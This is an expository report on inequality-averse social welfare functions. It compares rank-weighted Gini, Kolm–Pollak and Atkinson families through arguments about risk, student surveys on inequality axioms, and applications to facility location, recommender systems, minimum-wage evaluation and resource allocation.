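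Buchak cannot easily reject either statewise dominance or ex ante Pareto. Her theory of individual choice implies the first, and she wants policies to be justifiable to every person, which seems to require the second. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself can more easily reject ex ante Pareto, since an impersonal value may sometimes outweigh what everyone would choose for themselves. Nebel presents the result as a reason to doubt Buchak's argument, not as a refutation of rank weights.

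The families differ in the last column of the table. If Cat and Dan have constant absolute risk aversion of κ and the planner uses the same κ for inequality and risk, all three methods give the same Kolm–Pollak score, because a Kolm–Pollak equivalent can be computed group by group, whether the groups are people or outcomes of a coin toss. The drawback is that inequality aversion is then only risk aversion. If Cat and Dan are neutral towards risks to their well-being, a planner with κ above 0 faces the conflict that Harsanyi described.

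For rank weights, and for any other function that violates separability, the trouble is more general. Two people can have (32, 32) or (16, 64), and two others have either 32 each or 80 each. The ordinary Gini function prefers (32, 32) if the others have 32, by 32 to 27, and (16, 64) if the others have 80, by 47 to 44. Now toss a coin to decide what the others have:

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
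| X | (32, 32, 32, 32) | (16, 64, 80, 80) |
| Y | (16, 64, 32, 32) | (32, 32, 80, 80) |

X has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, but each person has the same chances under X as under Y. The first person, for instance, has an equal chance of 32 and 16 under both. A planner must either prefer X, although nobody has a reason to, or be indifferent between X and Y, although Y's outcome is certain to be worse. Under a separable function, X cannot have the better outcome on both sides of the coin, because what the others have cannot change the ranking of (32, 32) and (16, 64).

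### Which principle to give up

Defenders of inequality aversion have rejected different parts of Harsanyi's argument. Adler denies that a policy must be better whenever everyone has a higher expected level, as do Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve in joint work. In the coin toss, the planner knows that somebody will end up at 0, even though nobody yet knows who. Diamond instead denied that social preferences must maximise expected value.

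Broome explains the fairness of the toss differently. He holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and he also bases his account of the value of equality in *Weighing Goods* on this idea. If Ana and Ben have equal claims to a benefit that only one can have, a lottery treats those claims more equally than simply choosing Ana. On this view, unfairness to a person can count as a harm to that person. Ben's level would then be lower if he were passed over without a chance, and the first two rows of the Diamond table would no longer contain the same outcomes. The drawback is that the levels must be known before the function can be applied, and they now depend on how the planner reached the decision.

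Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, argue for concern about both unequal outcomes and unequal expectations. Averaging the people-first and chances-first scores, as in the earlier example, ranks the coin toss above giving the benefit to Ana, but the conflict returns when the toss is compared with the safe policy, which scores 3.5. With the Kolm–Pollak function, the toss scores 3.61 and ranks above the safe policy, even though its outcome is worse whichever way the coin lands. With the ordinary Gini function, the toss scores 3 and ranks below the safe policy, even though it gives both people higher expected levels.

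Fleurbaey has also proposed ranking policies by the expected equally distributed equivalent, which is the people-first method. Combined with a Kolm–Pollak function, it is separable for certain outcomes and respects people's expectations whenever they share the same fate. But as Spears and Zuber note, the combination is not separable under risk, so the wellbeing of the dead can again affect the ranking. Suppose that Ana is the only person alive and can have either 3.5 for certain or an equal chance of 0 and 8. With κ = 0.1 and only Ana counted, the gamble is better, with an expected equivalent of 4 against 3.5. If ten dead people who each had 8 are included, the certain 3.5 is better, with 7.50 against 7.47.

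## What people accept when asked

Philosophers test separability and rank weights against their own judgements about cases. Economists have also asked other people about the axioms, mostly students who had not yet studied inequality measurement. In the best-known questionnaire, respondents judge which of two income distributions is more unequal, not which is better. A student can think (10, 16, 20) more unequal than (5, 8, 10) and still prefer it, because everyone has more. The answers are therefore direct evidence about people's concepts of inequality but only indirect evidence about welfare functions.

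### Doubling incomes and adding to them

Amiel and Cowell (*Measurement of Income Inequality*, 1992) put numerical and verbal questions to 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany. Jancewicz (*Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*) gave a translation of the questions to 132 students in Warsaw and interviewed ten of them, nine of whom had given inconsistent answers. Ueda and Hasegawa (*Perception of Income Distribution*, 2002) put the same questions to 398 students at two Japanese universities.

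The students compared (5, 8, 10) with (10, 16, 20), which doubles every amount, and with (10, 13, 15), which adds 5 to each. On the relative view, doubling leaves inequality unchanged and the equal addition lowers it, while on the absolute view doubling raises inequality and the equal addition leaves it unchanged. Later questions described the same two changes in words.

| Percentage of students | Amiel and Cowell | Jancewicz, Poland | Ueda and Hasegawa, Japan |
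|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling leaves inequality unchanged (numbers) | 51 | 42 | 24 |
| Doubling leaves inequality unchanged (words) | 47 | 45 | 19 |
| Equal addition leaves inequality unchanged (numbers) | 31 | 52 | 19 |
| Equal addition leaves inequality unchanged (words) | 35 | 60 | 49 |
| Both numerical answers fit the relative view | 37 | 16 | 13 |
| Both numerical answers fit the absolute view | 17 | 26 | 12 |
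| "Unchanged" in both numerical questions | 9 | 24 | 6 |

In the original sample, the relative view had about twice as many consistent supporters as the absolute view, but 46 percent of students gave a pair of answers that fit neither. In Poland the absolute view had more consistent supporters, possibly because the students had just learned about the variance, which does not change when everyone gains the same amount. In Japan, about half the students thought that doubling all incomes makes them more unequal.

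Answering "unchanged" to both questions implies that (1,000, 1,001, 1,002) and (1,000, 2,000, 3,000) are equally unequal, because subtracting 999 from everyone in the first and then multiplying by 1,000 gives the second. Some of the Polish interviewees had used "the same" to mean "I don't know". When Jancewicz asked those who had given this pair of answers to rank all three distributions together, most put them at different levels. Few of the Polish students answered consistently throughout. Only eight took the relative view in all five questions about doubling, adding and subtracting, and only ten took the absolute view.

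Jancewicz reports that Harrison and Seidl's 1994 survey also found low support for the axioms and many puzzling answers. Ballano and Ruiz-Castillo (1992), in *Searching by questionaire for the meaning of income inequality*, repeated the experiment but left more room for intermediate views and asked about political attitudes to redistribution. Economics and Poverty's *student views on inequality* describes a simpler survey that gave a similar split in three successive university classes in 2014 and 2015, with about half the students relativists and half absolutists.

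None of the questions in the table tests translation invariance as an axiom about welfare. To do that, a researcher would have to ask people to rank A = (1, 5, 9) against B = (3, 4, 5), and then (11, 15, 19) against (13, 14, 15), which adds 10 to every entry. A student who ranks by a generalised Gini function could give either the relative or the absolute answers, because these functions are compatible with both concepts of inequality.

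### Poor regions and rich regions

Amiel and Cowell (1997), in *Income transformation and income inequality*, found that people's views of inequality depend on the income levels they compare. Amiel and Cowell (2001), in *Risk and Inequality Perceptions*, give figures for 236 students, who compared pairs of regions in an imaginary country where the average income is 1,000 and basic needs cost 400. In each region, half the people have one income and half have a higher one.

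| First region | Second region | Second less unequal (%) | Equally unequal (%) | Second more unequal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (200, 400) | (400, 600), equal addition | 78 | 11 | 10 |
| (600, 900) | (900, 1,200), equal addition | 55 | 23 | 18 |
| (1,200, 1,800) | (1,800, 2,400), equal addition | 51 | 24 | 24 |
| (200, 400) | (400, 800), equal proportion | 40 | 28 | 29 |
| (600, 900) | (900, 1,350), equal proportion | 24 | 22 | 53 |
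| (1,200, 1,800) | (1,800, 2,700), equal proportion | 16 | 24 | 59 |

At every income level, no more than 28 percent said that inequality stayed the same after either a proportional or an equal absolute change. When everyone's income doubled from a low level, the largest group thought inequality had fallen. For proportional increases at higher incomes, most thought it had risen. When asked in words, 41 percent of 186 students said the effect depends on the levels of income, 32 percent said proportional changes leave inequality unaltered, and 11 percent said equal absolute changes do.

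The first and fourth rows are hard to interpret because the poorer half of the region moves from half the cost of basic needs to exactly that cost. Students may have been responding to the end of destitution rather than to the change in inequality.

Another 346 students saw the same numbers presented as a lottery and judged which region was riskier for a migrant with an equal chance of joining either half. For the move from (200, 400) to (400, 800), 70 percent thought the second region less risky, but only 40 percent of the other group had thought it less unequal. The two groups' answers differed significantly in seven of the nine numerical questions, which is evidence against equating people's aversion to inequality with their aversion to risk.

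### Transfers between neighbours

Support for the Pigou–Dalton principle depends heavily on the form of the question. When the question described in words a person giving income to someone who has less, and still having more afterwards, 60 percent of the original sample said that inequality had fallen, as did 55 percent of the Polish sample and 56 percent of the Japanese sample. The numerical version compared (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13), where the person at 7 has given one unit to the person at 4. Only 35 percent of the original sample thought the second distribution less unequal, and 42 percent thought it more unequal. The Polish and Japanese results were similar.

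Every Kolm–Pollak function with κ above 0, and every generalised Gini function with strictly falling weights, ranks the second distribution higher. But the transfer, like others between people in the middle, fails all three of the tests that Chateauneuf and Moyes distinguish as stricter than the transfer principle, and some of the students who rejected it may have been applying one of those tests.

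The interviews only partly support this reading. Several students disliked the change because it broke up an evenly spaced sequence or left the poorest person isolated, but most had not noticed that it was a transfer. In the verbal question they had pictured a rich person giving to a poor one, not a poor person giving to an even poorer one. One said the principle "seems fair, except in the case here". When faced with the conflict, interviewees reluctantly withdrew their support for the principle or revised their numerical answer.

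### Unaffected people and a lone poor person

To test separability, the students compared (4, 8, 9) with (5, 6, 10), and then the same two distributions with two more people at 7 in each. Separability says that the incomes of unaffected people should not matter, so a supporter of the axiom gives the same answer both times. In the original and Japanese samples 57 percent did so, and in Poland about half. Fewer students supported separability when asked in words about merging two societies with identical third societies, with 40 percent doing so in the original sample, 27 percent in Poland and 30 percent in Japan. More students said they would need to know the exact distributions.

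The numerical test cannot distinguish the two families. Its distributions, (4, 8, 9) and (5, 6, 10), are mirror images, since subtracting each level in the first from 14 gives the levels in the second, and the extra people at 7 preserve the symmetry. The ordinary Gini function therefore ranks the two equally with and without the extra people. The single-series functions with δ above 2 prefer (5, 6, 10) both times, as do the Kolm–Pollak functions. A student who ranked distributions by a Gini function would therefore count as a supporter of separability. Some Polish students also saw the symmetry among three people but missed it among five, so they counted as opponents for an irrelevant reason. A sharper test would offer (2, 6) and (3, 4) with a third person at 0 and then at 10, because the ordinary Gini function reverses its ranking between those cases.

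The most troublesome answers for both families came from a question about how inequality changes as people become rich one at a time, from (5, 5, 5, 10) to (5, 5, 10, 10) to (5, 10, 10, 10). The most common answer was that inequality first falls and then rises, given by 42 percent of the original sample, 48 percent in Poland and 43 percent in Japan. No function in either family can give this pattern. Both families measure inequality as the gap between the mean and the equally distributed equivalent. Each person who becomes rich raises the mean by the same amount, but raises the equivalent by at least as much as the previous person did, so once the gap begins to shrink, it cannot widen again. With the ordinary Gini function the gap is 0.94, then 1.25, then 0.94 again.

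Ueda and Hasegawa infer that people see more inequality when the rich and the poor are unequal in number. Their Japanese students also thought a lone poor person worse than a lone rich one, with 53 percent judging (5, 10, 10, 10) more unequal than (5, 5, 5, 10). In the original sample, 53 percent judged the two equally unequal. If inequality is measured in absolute terms, the original sample's majority answer fits the ordinary Gini function, and the Japanese majority answer fits a Kolm–Pollak function or a single-series Gini with δ = 3.

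### Estimates of inequality aversion

Other researchers assume a family of functions and estimate its parameter from choices like the one between A and B, by finding the value at which respondents are indifferent. Fleurbaey and Zambrano report two such estimates of the Atkinson parameter ε. Hurley and colleagues (2020) found a mean of 3.27 in a representative sample of Ontario's population, and Venmans and Groom (2021) found a mean of 2.9 among students.

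Both values imply a strong preference for the poor. It is worth taking 9.6 dollars from someone to give one dollar to a person with half as much if ε is 3.27, and 7.5 dollars if ε is 2.9. The preference seems much milder when measured by the largest loss that an unlimited gain to someone else can justify, which is 26 percent of a person's income at 3.27 and 31 percent at 2.9.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed family of welfare functions. Suppose someone is indifferent between A and B. This answer fits an Atkinson function with ε of about 0.75, a Kolm–Pollak function with κ of about 0.212 and a single-series Gini function with δ of about 1.67. Only further questions can distinguish them. If everyone in both A and B gains 10, the Atkinson function ranks A higher and the other two still rank them equally. If all the original levels are instead multiplied by ten, the Kolm–Pollak function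 ranks B higher and the other two still rank them equally.

Researchers who assume the wrong family of welfare functions can also mistake a respondent's stable view for a changing one. The table shows what they would infer if they assumed an Atkinson function but the respondent's judgements followed a Kolm–Pollak function with κ = 0.1.

| Question | Respondent's answer | Inferred ε |
|---|---|---|
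| Small transfer from someone at 20 to someone at 10 | 2.72 units lost per unit gained | 1.44 |
| Small transfer from someone at 40 to someone at 20 | 7.39 units lost per unit gained | 2.89 |
| Greatest loss for someone at 20, for another's unlimited gain | 6.93 units | 2.63 |
| Greatest loss for someone at 40, for another's unlimited gain | 6.93 units | 4.64 |

Someone who follows the ordinary Gini function would look even stranger. If they value one unit for the worst-off as much as five for the best-off, the inferred ε is 2.3 when the best-off has twice as much as the worst-off, and 16.9 when the best-off has only 10 percent more. For the same reason, no single κ corresponds to the Ontario estimate. With income measured in thousands of dollars, an Atkinson function with ε = 3.27 behaves locally like a Kolm–Pollak function with κ = 0.16 at an income of $20,000, but with κ = 0.065 at $50,000.

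The leaky-transfer and maximum-sacrifice questions can give different values of ε even when the assumed family is right, because they draw attention to different losses. A respondent may refuse to waste more than half of any transfer from someone with twice as much as the recipient, which requires ε to be at most 1. The same person may also think nobody should lose more than a quarter of their income for another's gain, which requires ε to be at least 3.41. No separable function satisfies both judgements at every level of income. If the value of an extra unit never falls by more than half when income doubles, each doubling adds at least as much to f as the one before, so f has no upper limit. A large enough gain for one person can then justify any loss short of everything for another. A respondent who learns this has to give up one of the two judgements, and the estimate depends on which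 one they give up.

The scenario in which the numbers are presented may also affect people's answers. In *Dissecting Inequality-Averse Preferences*, Bergolo, Burdin and colleagues asked more than 1,800 Uruguayan students to choose a society for a hypothetical grandchild. Such a choice can reflect both dislike of inequality and worry about the grandchild's position in that society.

### How much the answers count

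Ordinary usage is strong evidence of what the word "inequality" means. Jancewicz adds a political reason to consult the public, that policymakers care about inequality mainly because citizens do. The samples are weak evidence of public opinion, though, because they consist of students who were not randomly selected.

A majority for or against an ethical axiom proves little. An axiom covers every case, so someone who agrees with its wording while thinking of a favourable case has not necessarily accepted what it implies. Rejecting one instance is stronger evidence, but only if the respondent understood what the instance involves, and many had not. Answers that people keep after someone has shown them the conflict deserve more weight than the percentages, but the interviews produced only a handful of these.

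The questions are also about money, not well-being. If an extra dollar adds less to a richer person's well-being, the 78 percent who saw less inequality in (400, 600) than in (200, 400) could all hold the absolute view of inequality in well-being.

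## Uses in measurement and allocation

In health measurement, the choice between an Atkinson and a Kolm–Pollak function can depend on a single axiom. *On the measurement of the (multidimensional) inequality of health distributions* (Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal, 2013) describes each person by a state of health and a lifespan. Basic axioms, including anonymity and full separability, allow each pair to be converted into "healthy years equivalents", the number of years in perfect health that would be just as good for society. The paper then adds a transfer principle and one invariance condition, which applies only when everyone is in perfect health. The result is a sum of powers, as in the Atkinson family, if the ranking must not change when all lifespans are multiplied by the same number, and the Kolm–Pollak sum if it must not change when the same number of years is added to all lifespans.

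Because a lifespan can be zero, the power form allows only exponents between 0 and 1, which rules out the geometric mean and anything more averse to inequality. The Kolm–Pollak form allows any κ above 0, but it requires that adding the same number of years to every lifespan leave the ranking of distributions unchanged. Since a lifespan has a natural zero, a health planner who accepts this condition accepts a claim about real gains in life.

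### Pollution, distance and other burdens

For pollution or the distance to a shop, less is better. Let z_i be person i's distance to the nearest shop. An analyst can turn distance into a good by subtracting it from some reference distance M. The Kolm–Pollak equivalent of the levels M − z_i is then M minus

(1/κ) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(κz_i)].

Maximising welfare therefore means minimising this expression, the distance that would be as bad as the actual distances if everyone had to travel it. It differs from the formula for goods only in the sign of κ. It exceeds the mean when distances are unequal and approaches the longest distance as κ grows. For distances of 1, 5 and 9 kilometres and κ = 0.1, it is 5.53 kilometres.

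In *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024) list six requirements from environmental justice research for a measure of this kind. They credit Maguire and Sheriff (2020) with introducing the Kolm–Pollak equivalent as the measure that meets all six. The table applies these requirements to the functions in this report and to the Gini coefficient.

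| Requirement | Kolm–Pollak | Generalised Gini | Atkinson | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: it does not matter who has which level | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Population independence: copying the population changes nothing | yes | yes, with suitable weights | yes | yes |
| Scale dependence: the general level matters, not only the spread | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Principle of transfers | yes | yes, if weights strictly fall | yes, for goods | yes |
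| Mirror property: a burden and the matching good give the same ranking | yes | yes | no | no |
| Separability | yes | no | yes | no |

"Scale dependence" only rules out measures that would prefer everyone earning $1 to half the people earning $5 and half earning $10, so it is not the opposite of scale invariance.

The mirror property leads to translation invariance. Changing M adds the same amount to everyone's level, so the ranking of burdens is the same for every M only if the ranking of goods is translation invariant. Only the Kolm–Pollak family satisfies both this condition and the other axioms in the earlier derivation.

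An Atkinson function can rank the same distances differently depending on the choice of M. For distances of (1, 5, 9) and (5, 6, 7), M = 10 gives the levels of A and B in reverse order, and the geometric mean prefers the second set. With M = 20, everyone has 10 more, and it prefers the first, as in the earlier example. Applying the geometric mean directly to the distances is worse. It gives (1, 5, 9) an equivalent of 3.56, so a planner who minimised it would prefer these distances to 4 kilometres for everyone.

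Some studies of access measure a good instead. Essus and Rachunok (2024), in *Electric Vehicles Limit Equitable Access to Essential Services During Blackouts*, estimate how much charge electric cars would have left after a two-week blackout, given how far households drive to supermarkets, schools and parks. The mean is 49.7 kWh in Chicago and 36.4 kWh in Nashville, and the equally distributed equivalents are 47.1 kWh and 28.4 kWh. The loss from inequality is therefore about three times as large in Nashville.

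### Setting κ from the data

Since κ is defined per unit of whatever the analyst measures, a value chosen for kilometres is wrong for metres. Horton and colleagues start from a unit-free parameter ε, usually between 0.5 and 2 in size, and set κ = αε, where

α = Σz_i / Σz_i².

For burdens, ε and κ are negative, and the values here are their absolute values. Near a level z, an Atkinson function with parameter ε behaves like a Kolm–Pollak function with κ = ε/z. No single κ can match this at every level, but the formula's α brings the products αz_i as close to 1 as possible in the least-squares sense. For A = (1, 5, 9), α is 15/107, or about 0.14, and for B = (3, 4, 5) it is 12/50, or 0.24.

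An analyst who recomputes κ for each distribution loses translation invariance. The table treats the levels as goods and uses ε = 2.

| Distribution | ξ with κ fixed at 0.28 | Recomputed κ | ξ with recomputed κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 5, 9) | 3.64 | 0.28 | 3.64 |
| B = (3, 4, 5) | 3.91 | 0.48 | 3.84 |
| A + 10 | 13.64 | 0.13 | 14.34 |
| B + 10 | 13.91 | 0.14 | 13.95 |

With a fixed κ, B is better both before and after everyone gains 10. If κ is recomputed after the gain, the ranking reverses, as it does under the geometric mean. Recomputing κ makes the ranking scale invariant rather than translation invariant, because multiplying all levels by ten divides κ by ten. The formula that combines regional equivalents into a national one also no longer holds, because it requires every region to use the same κ.

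The remedy is to compute α once, from a baseline, and use it for every option. In *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States*, Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024) compute α from the distances people currently walk to a supermarket, so all plans for one city are compared with the same function. But as the formula is written, each city gets its own κ, so their ranking of 500 cities compares equivalents from slightly different functions.

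A baseline can also be far from the distribution that a plan produces. Horton and colleagues tested moving all the polling sites in five American cities. They intended an ε of 2, but measured against the new distances it was only between 0.55 and 1.56. Solving again with α taken from the first solution brought ε to between 1.98 and 2.01. The correction made little practical difference, since the equivalents of the two solutions differed by less than 1 percent in every city.

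### Where to put a supermarket

Full separability simplifies computation. If a planner must choose sites for new shops and assign each residential block to one shop, they can calculate exp(κ × distance) in advance for every pair of block and site. Minimising the Kolm–Pollak equivalent then means minimising the population-weighted sum of these numbers over the chosen pairs. This is the same kind of problem as minimising the average distance, with exp(κ × distance) in place of distance. For New York, with 30,094 census blocks and 8,274 possible sites, Horton and colleagues solved it for ten new shops in 146 minutes. Minimising the average distance took 141 minutes, and minimising the longest distance took 286.

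The main comparison covers 348 of the 500 largest American cities, with ε set to 1 and the plan that minimises average distance as the reference. The "mixed objective" weights the average distance by 0.9 and the longest by 0.1.

| Change from the reference plan, in metres | 1 new shop | 5 new shops | 10 new shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolm–Pollak: average distance | +10 | +5 | +3 |
| Kolm–Pollak: longest distance | −319 | −376 | −429 |
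| Mixed objective: average distance | +27 | +33 | +27 |
| Mixed objective: longest distance | −723 | −1,188 | −1,226 |

The mixed objective shortens the longest distance more, but it also raises the average more. Because it depends only on the average and the maximum, it ranks distances of (0, 80, 100) and (40, 40, 100) equally, while the Kolm–Pollak function ranks the second higher.

The food-access study uses the same method to estimate how many more supermarkets cities would need to reach a target equivalent distance. Miami's equivalent distance is 1,040 metres, a walk of 12 to 13 minutes, which ranks it 12th of the 500 cities. Miami would need 12 more supermarkets to lower this to 800 metres, and more than 100 to lower it to 400. A quarter of the cities could reach 1,200 metres with five or fewer new supermarkets. The study considers only the distance to the nearest supermarket, not how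 many customers it can serve or how pleasant the walk is.

The Kolm–Pollak equivalent distance is in metres, so planners can trade it against other considerations. In Gwinnett County, Georgia, Horton and colleagues looked for 20 early-voting sites while avoiding churches and fire stations where possible. The plan with the lowest equivalent, 3,197 metres, used eight such buildings. Excluding them all raised the equivalent to 3,524 metres. When each one was allowed only if it lowered the equivalent by about 41 metres, the resulting plan used two and had an equivalent of 3,263 metres.

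Planners can use a generalised Gini function for distances too, with the largest weight on the longest distance. Operations researchers call this the discrete ordered median problem. It is much harder to solve because a resident's weight depends on how far everyone else travels, so the weighted distances can't be calculated in advance. Horton and colleagues report that one specialised algorithm solved about a quarter of test problems with 500 blocks and 500 sites within two hours.

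### Optimising with sorted weights

The problem becomes easier when the planner can randomise. Do and Usunier study recommender systems that draw each user's ranked list of items at random, with the designer choosing the probability that each item appears in each position. A user's expected satisfaction and an item's expected exposure are weighted sums of these probabilities, and any mixture of two lotteries is another lottery. A generalised Gini function is concave because it is a minimum of weighted sums, so a solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. If the weights rose from the worst-off to the best-off, a search could get stuck at an inferior solution.

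When two people swap ranks, their weights jump, so the score has kinks where fast search methods can fail. Do and Usunier smooth the function by letting people with nearly equal levels share their weights. If the two worst-off of three people are tied, for example, each gets 4/9 under the ordinary Gini weights, instead of one getting 5/9 and the other 3/9. Calculating the shared weights takes little more work than sorting the levels. The method reduces the smoothing as the search proceeds, so the solution approaches the optimum of the original function.

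They tested the method on music data from Last.fm (about 2,000 users and 2,500 artists) and film ratings from MovieLens (15,000 users and 15,000 films). It gave better trade-offs between users' total satisfaction and equal exposure than the alternatives they tried. This is unsurprising because they measured inequality with the Gini index, which only their method optimised directly. The comparison with an unsmoothed search is more informative. That search stalled at a worse solution on the Last.fm data and reached the optimum more slowly than their method on MovieLens.

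A theoretical result gives a stronger argument for rank weights. A policy is *Lorenz-efficient* if any other policy that raises the total for the k worst-off users or the k least-exposed items, for some k, lowers another such total. Every Lorenz-efficient policy maximises some combination of a generalised Gini function for users and one for items. Maximising sums of powers, as earlier work did, cannot in general produce all of these policies.

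### Rank weights in policy evaluation

Economists often summarise a policy by its average effect on the people it reached, which gives everyone the same weight. Ghanem, Kédagni and Mourifié (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings*, use rank weights instead. Since ordinary Gini welfare is the mean times (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient, the effect of a policy splits into two parts:

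(change in the mean) × (1 − G with the policy) − (mean without the policy) × (change in G).

From A to B, the mean falls by 1 and G falls from 0.356 to 0.111. The lower mean reduces welfare by 0.89 and the lower G raises it by 1.22, so welfare rises by 0.33.

Ghanem and colleagues apply this to American states that raised their minimum wage by at least 25 cents between 2010 and 2015, counting unemployed people as earning nothing. They use other states to infer what wages would have been without the increase, assuming that the statistical link between a worker's place in the wage distribution and living in a state that raises its minimum stays the same over time. Because many workers earn exactly the minimum wage, this assumption gives only a range of possible effects. The table shows the ranges in dollars per hour, without accounting for sampling error.

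| Effect on | States with a minimum below $8 in 2010 | States with a minimum of $8 or more in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wage | −1.49 to 0.06 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Gini welfare, everyone | −0.21 to 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.36 |
| Gini welfare, lowest-paid 10 percent | 0.23 to 0.39 | 0.54 to 0.80 |

In the states that started below $8, the overall effect could be positive or negative, but the lowest-paid tenth clearly gained. The last row uses a Gini function that ranks people only within that tenth. Ranking them within the state or the whole country instead could change the result, because Gini functions are not separable.

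### One allocation algorithm for three families

*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, a February 2026 preprint by Kanad Pardeshi, Samsara Foubert and Aarti Singh, uses power means, Kolm–Pollak functions and generalised Gini functions in a single algorithm. In each round, a planner has k identical resources, such as tutoring slots, to allocate among n people, with at most one per person. The planner does not know in advance how much each person benefits on average. The planner chooses each person's chance of receiving a resource, and a person's level is that chance times their average benefit. The researchers prefer this chances-first method partly because everyone who misses out in a round gets zero, which makes several welfare functions uninformative.

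Maximising each function gives a very different lottery, even in a small case. Suppose one resource is available per round and three people would gain 1, 5 and 9 from it on average.

| Function | Chances of the people who gain 1, 5 and 9 | Expected levels |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 9 |
| Kolm–Pollak, κ = 0.1 | 0, 0.22, 0.78 | 0, 1.12, 6.99 |
| Ordinary Gini | 0, 0.64, 0.36 | 0, 3.21, 3.21 |
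| Geometric mean | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 1.67, 3 |
| Maximin | 0.76, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.76, 0.76, 0.76 |

The Gini function makes the levels of the second and third people exactly equal. Rank weights typically do this because the gain from narrowing the gap between two people does not shrink as the gap closes. The geometric mean gives everyone the same chance, regardless of how much they would gain.

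The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of each person's average benefit, set so that the true average very probably does not exceed it. It finds the lottery that would be best if these estimates were correct, which is easy because the welfare function is concave. It then draws the recipients, observes how much they benefit and updates their estimates. If no estimate is too low, the Pareto condition ensures that the lottery's estimated welfare is at least as high as the best achievable welfare, so the planner has a valid upper limit at every stage.

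Kolm–Pollak functions never magnify errors in the estimates. Power means magnify them by at most the ratio of the highest possible benefit to the lowest, and generalised Gini functions by at most the sum of their weights, which is 1 in the usual form.

The researchers measure the welfare lost during learning as *regret*, the total shortfall compared with using the best lottery from the first round. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret after T rounds grows no faster than n + √(nkT), multiplied by this largest magnification. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and once T is large, quadrupling the number of rounds halves its guaranteed upper limit. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because earlier work showed that regret of order √(nkT) is unavoidable in the utilitarian case.

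In simulations of 50 people with benefits between 0.1 and 1, run for up to 256,000 rounds, regret grew no faster than the square root of the number of rounds for all three families. It was highest when resources were neither very scarce nor plentiful. Under maximin, it rose until there were about 20 resources per round, then fell sharply, reaching zero at 50, when everyone received one. For power means, regret almost vanished at the geometric mean. There, the best lottery does not depend on the benefits, so they need not be learned.

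These simulations do not show which family is easiest to learn with. Each weight was 10 percent lower than the one before. The Gini function assigned these weights to ranks, as usual, but the power means and Kolm–Pollak functions assigned them to particular people and so violated anonymity. The algorithm also requires the planner to observe each recipient's benefit on a scale comparable between people, which is a demanding assumption for tutoring or health visits.
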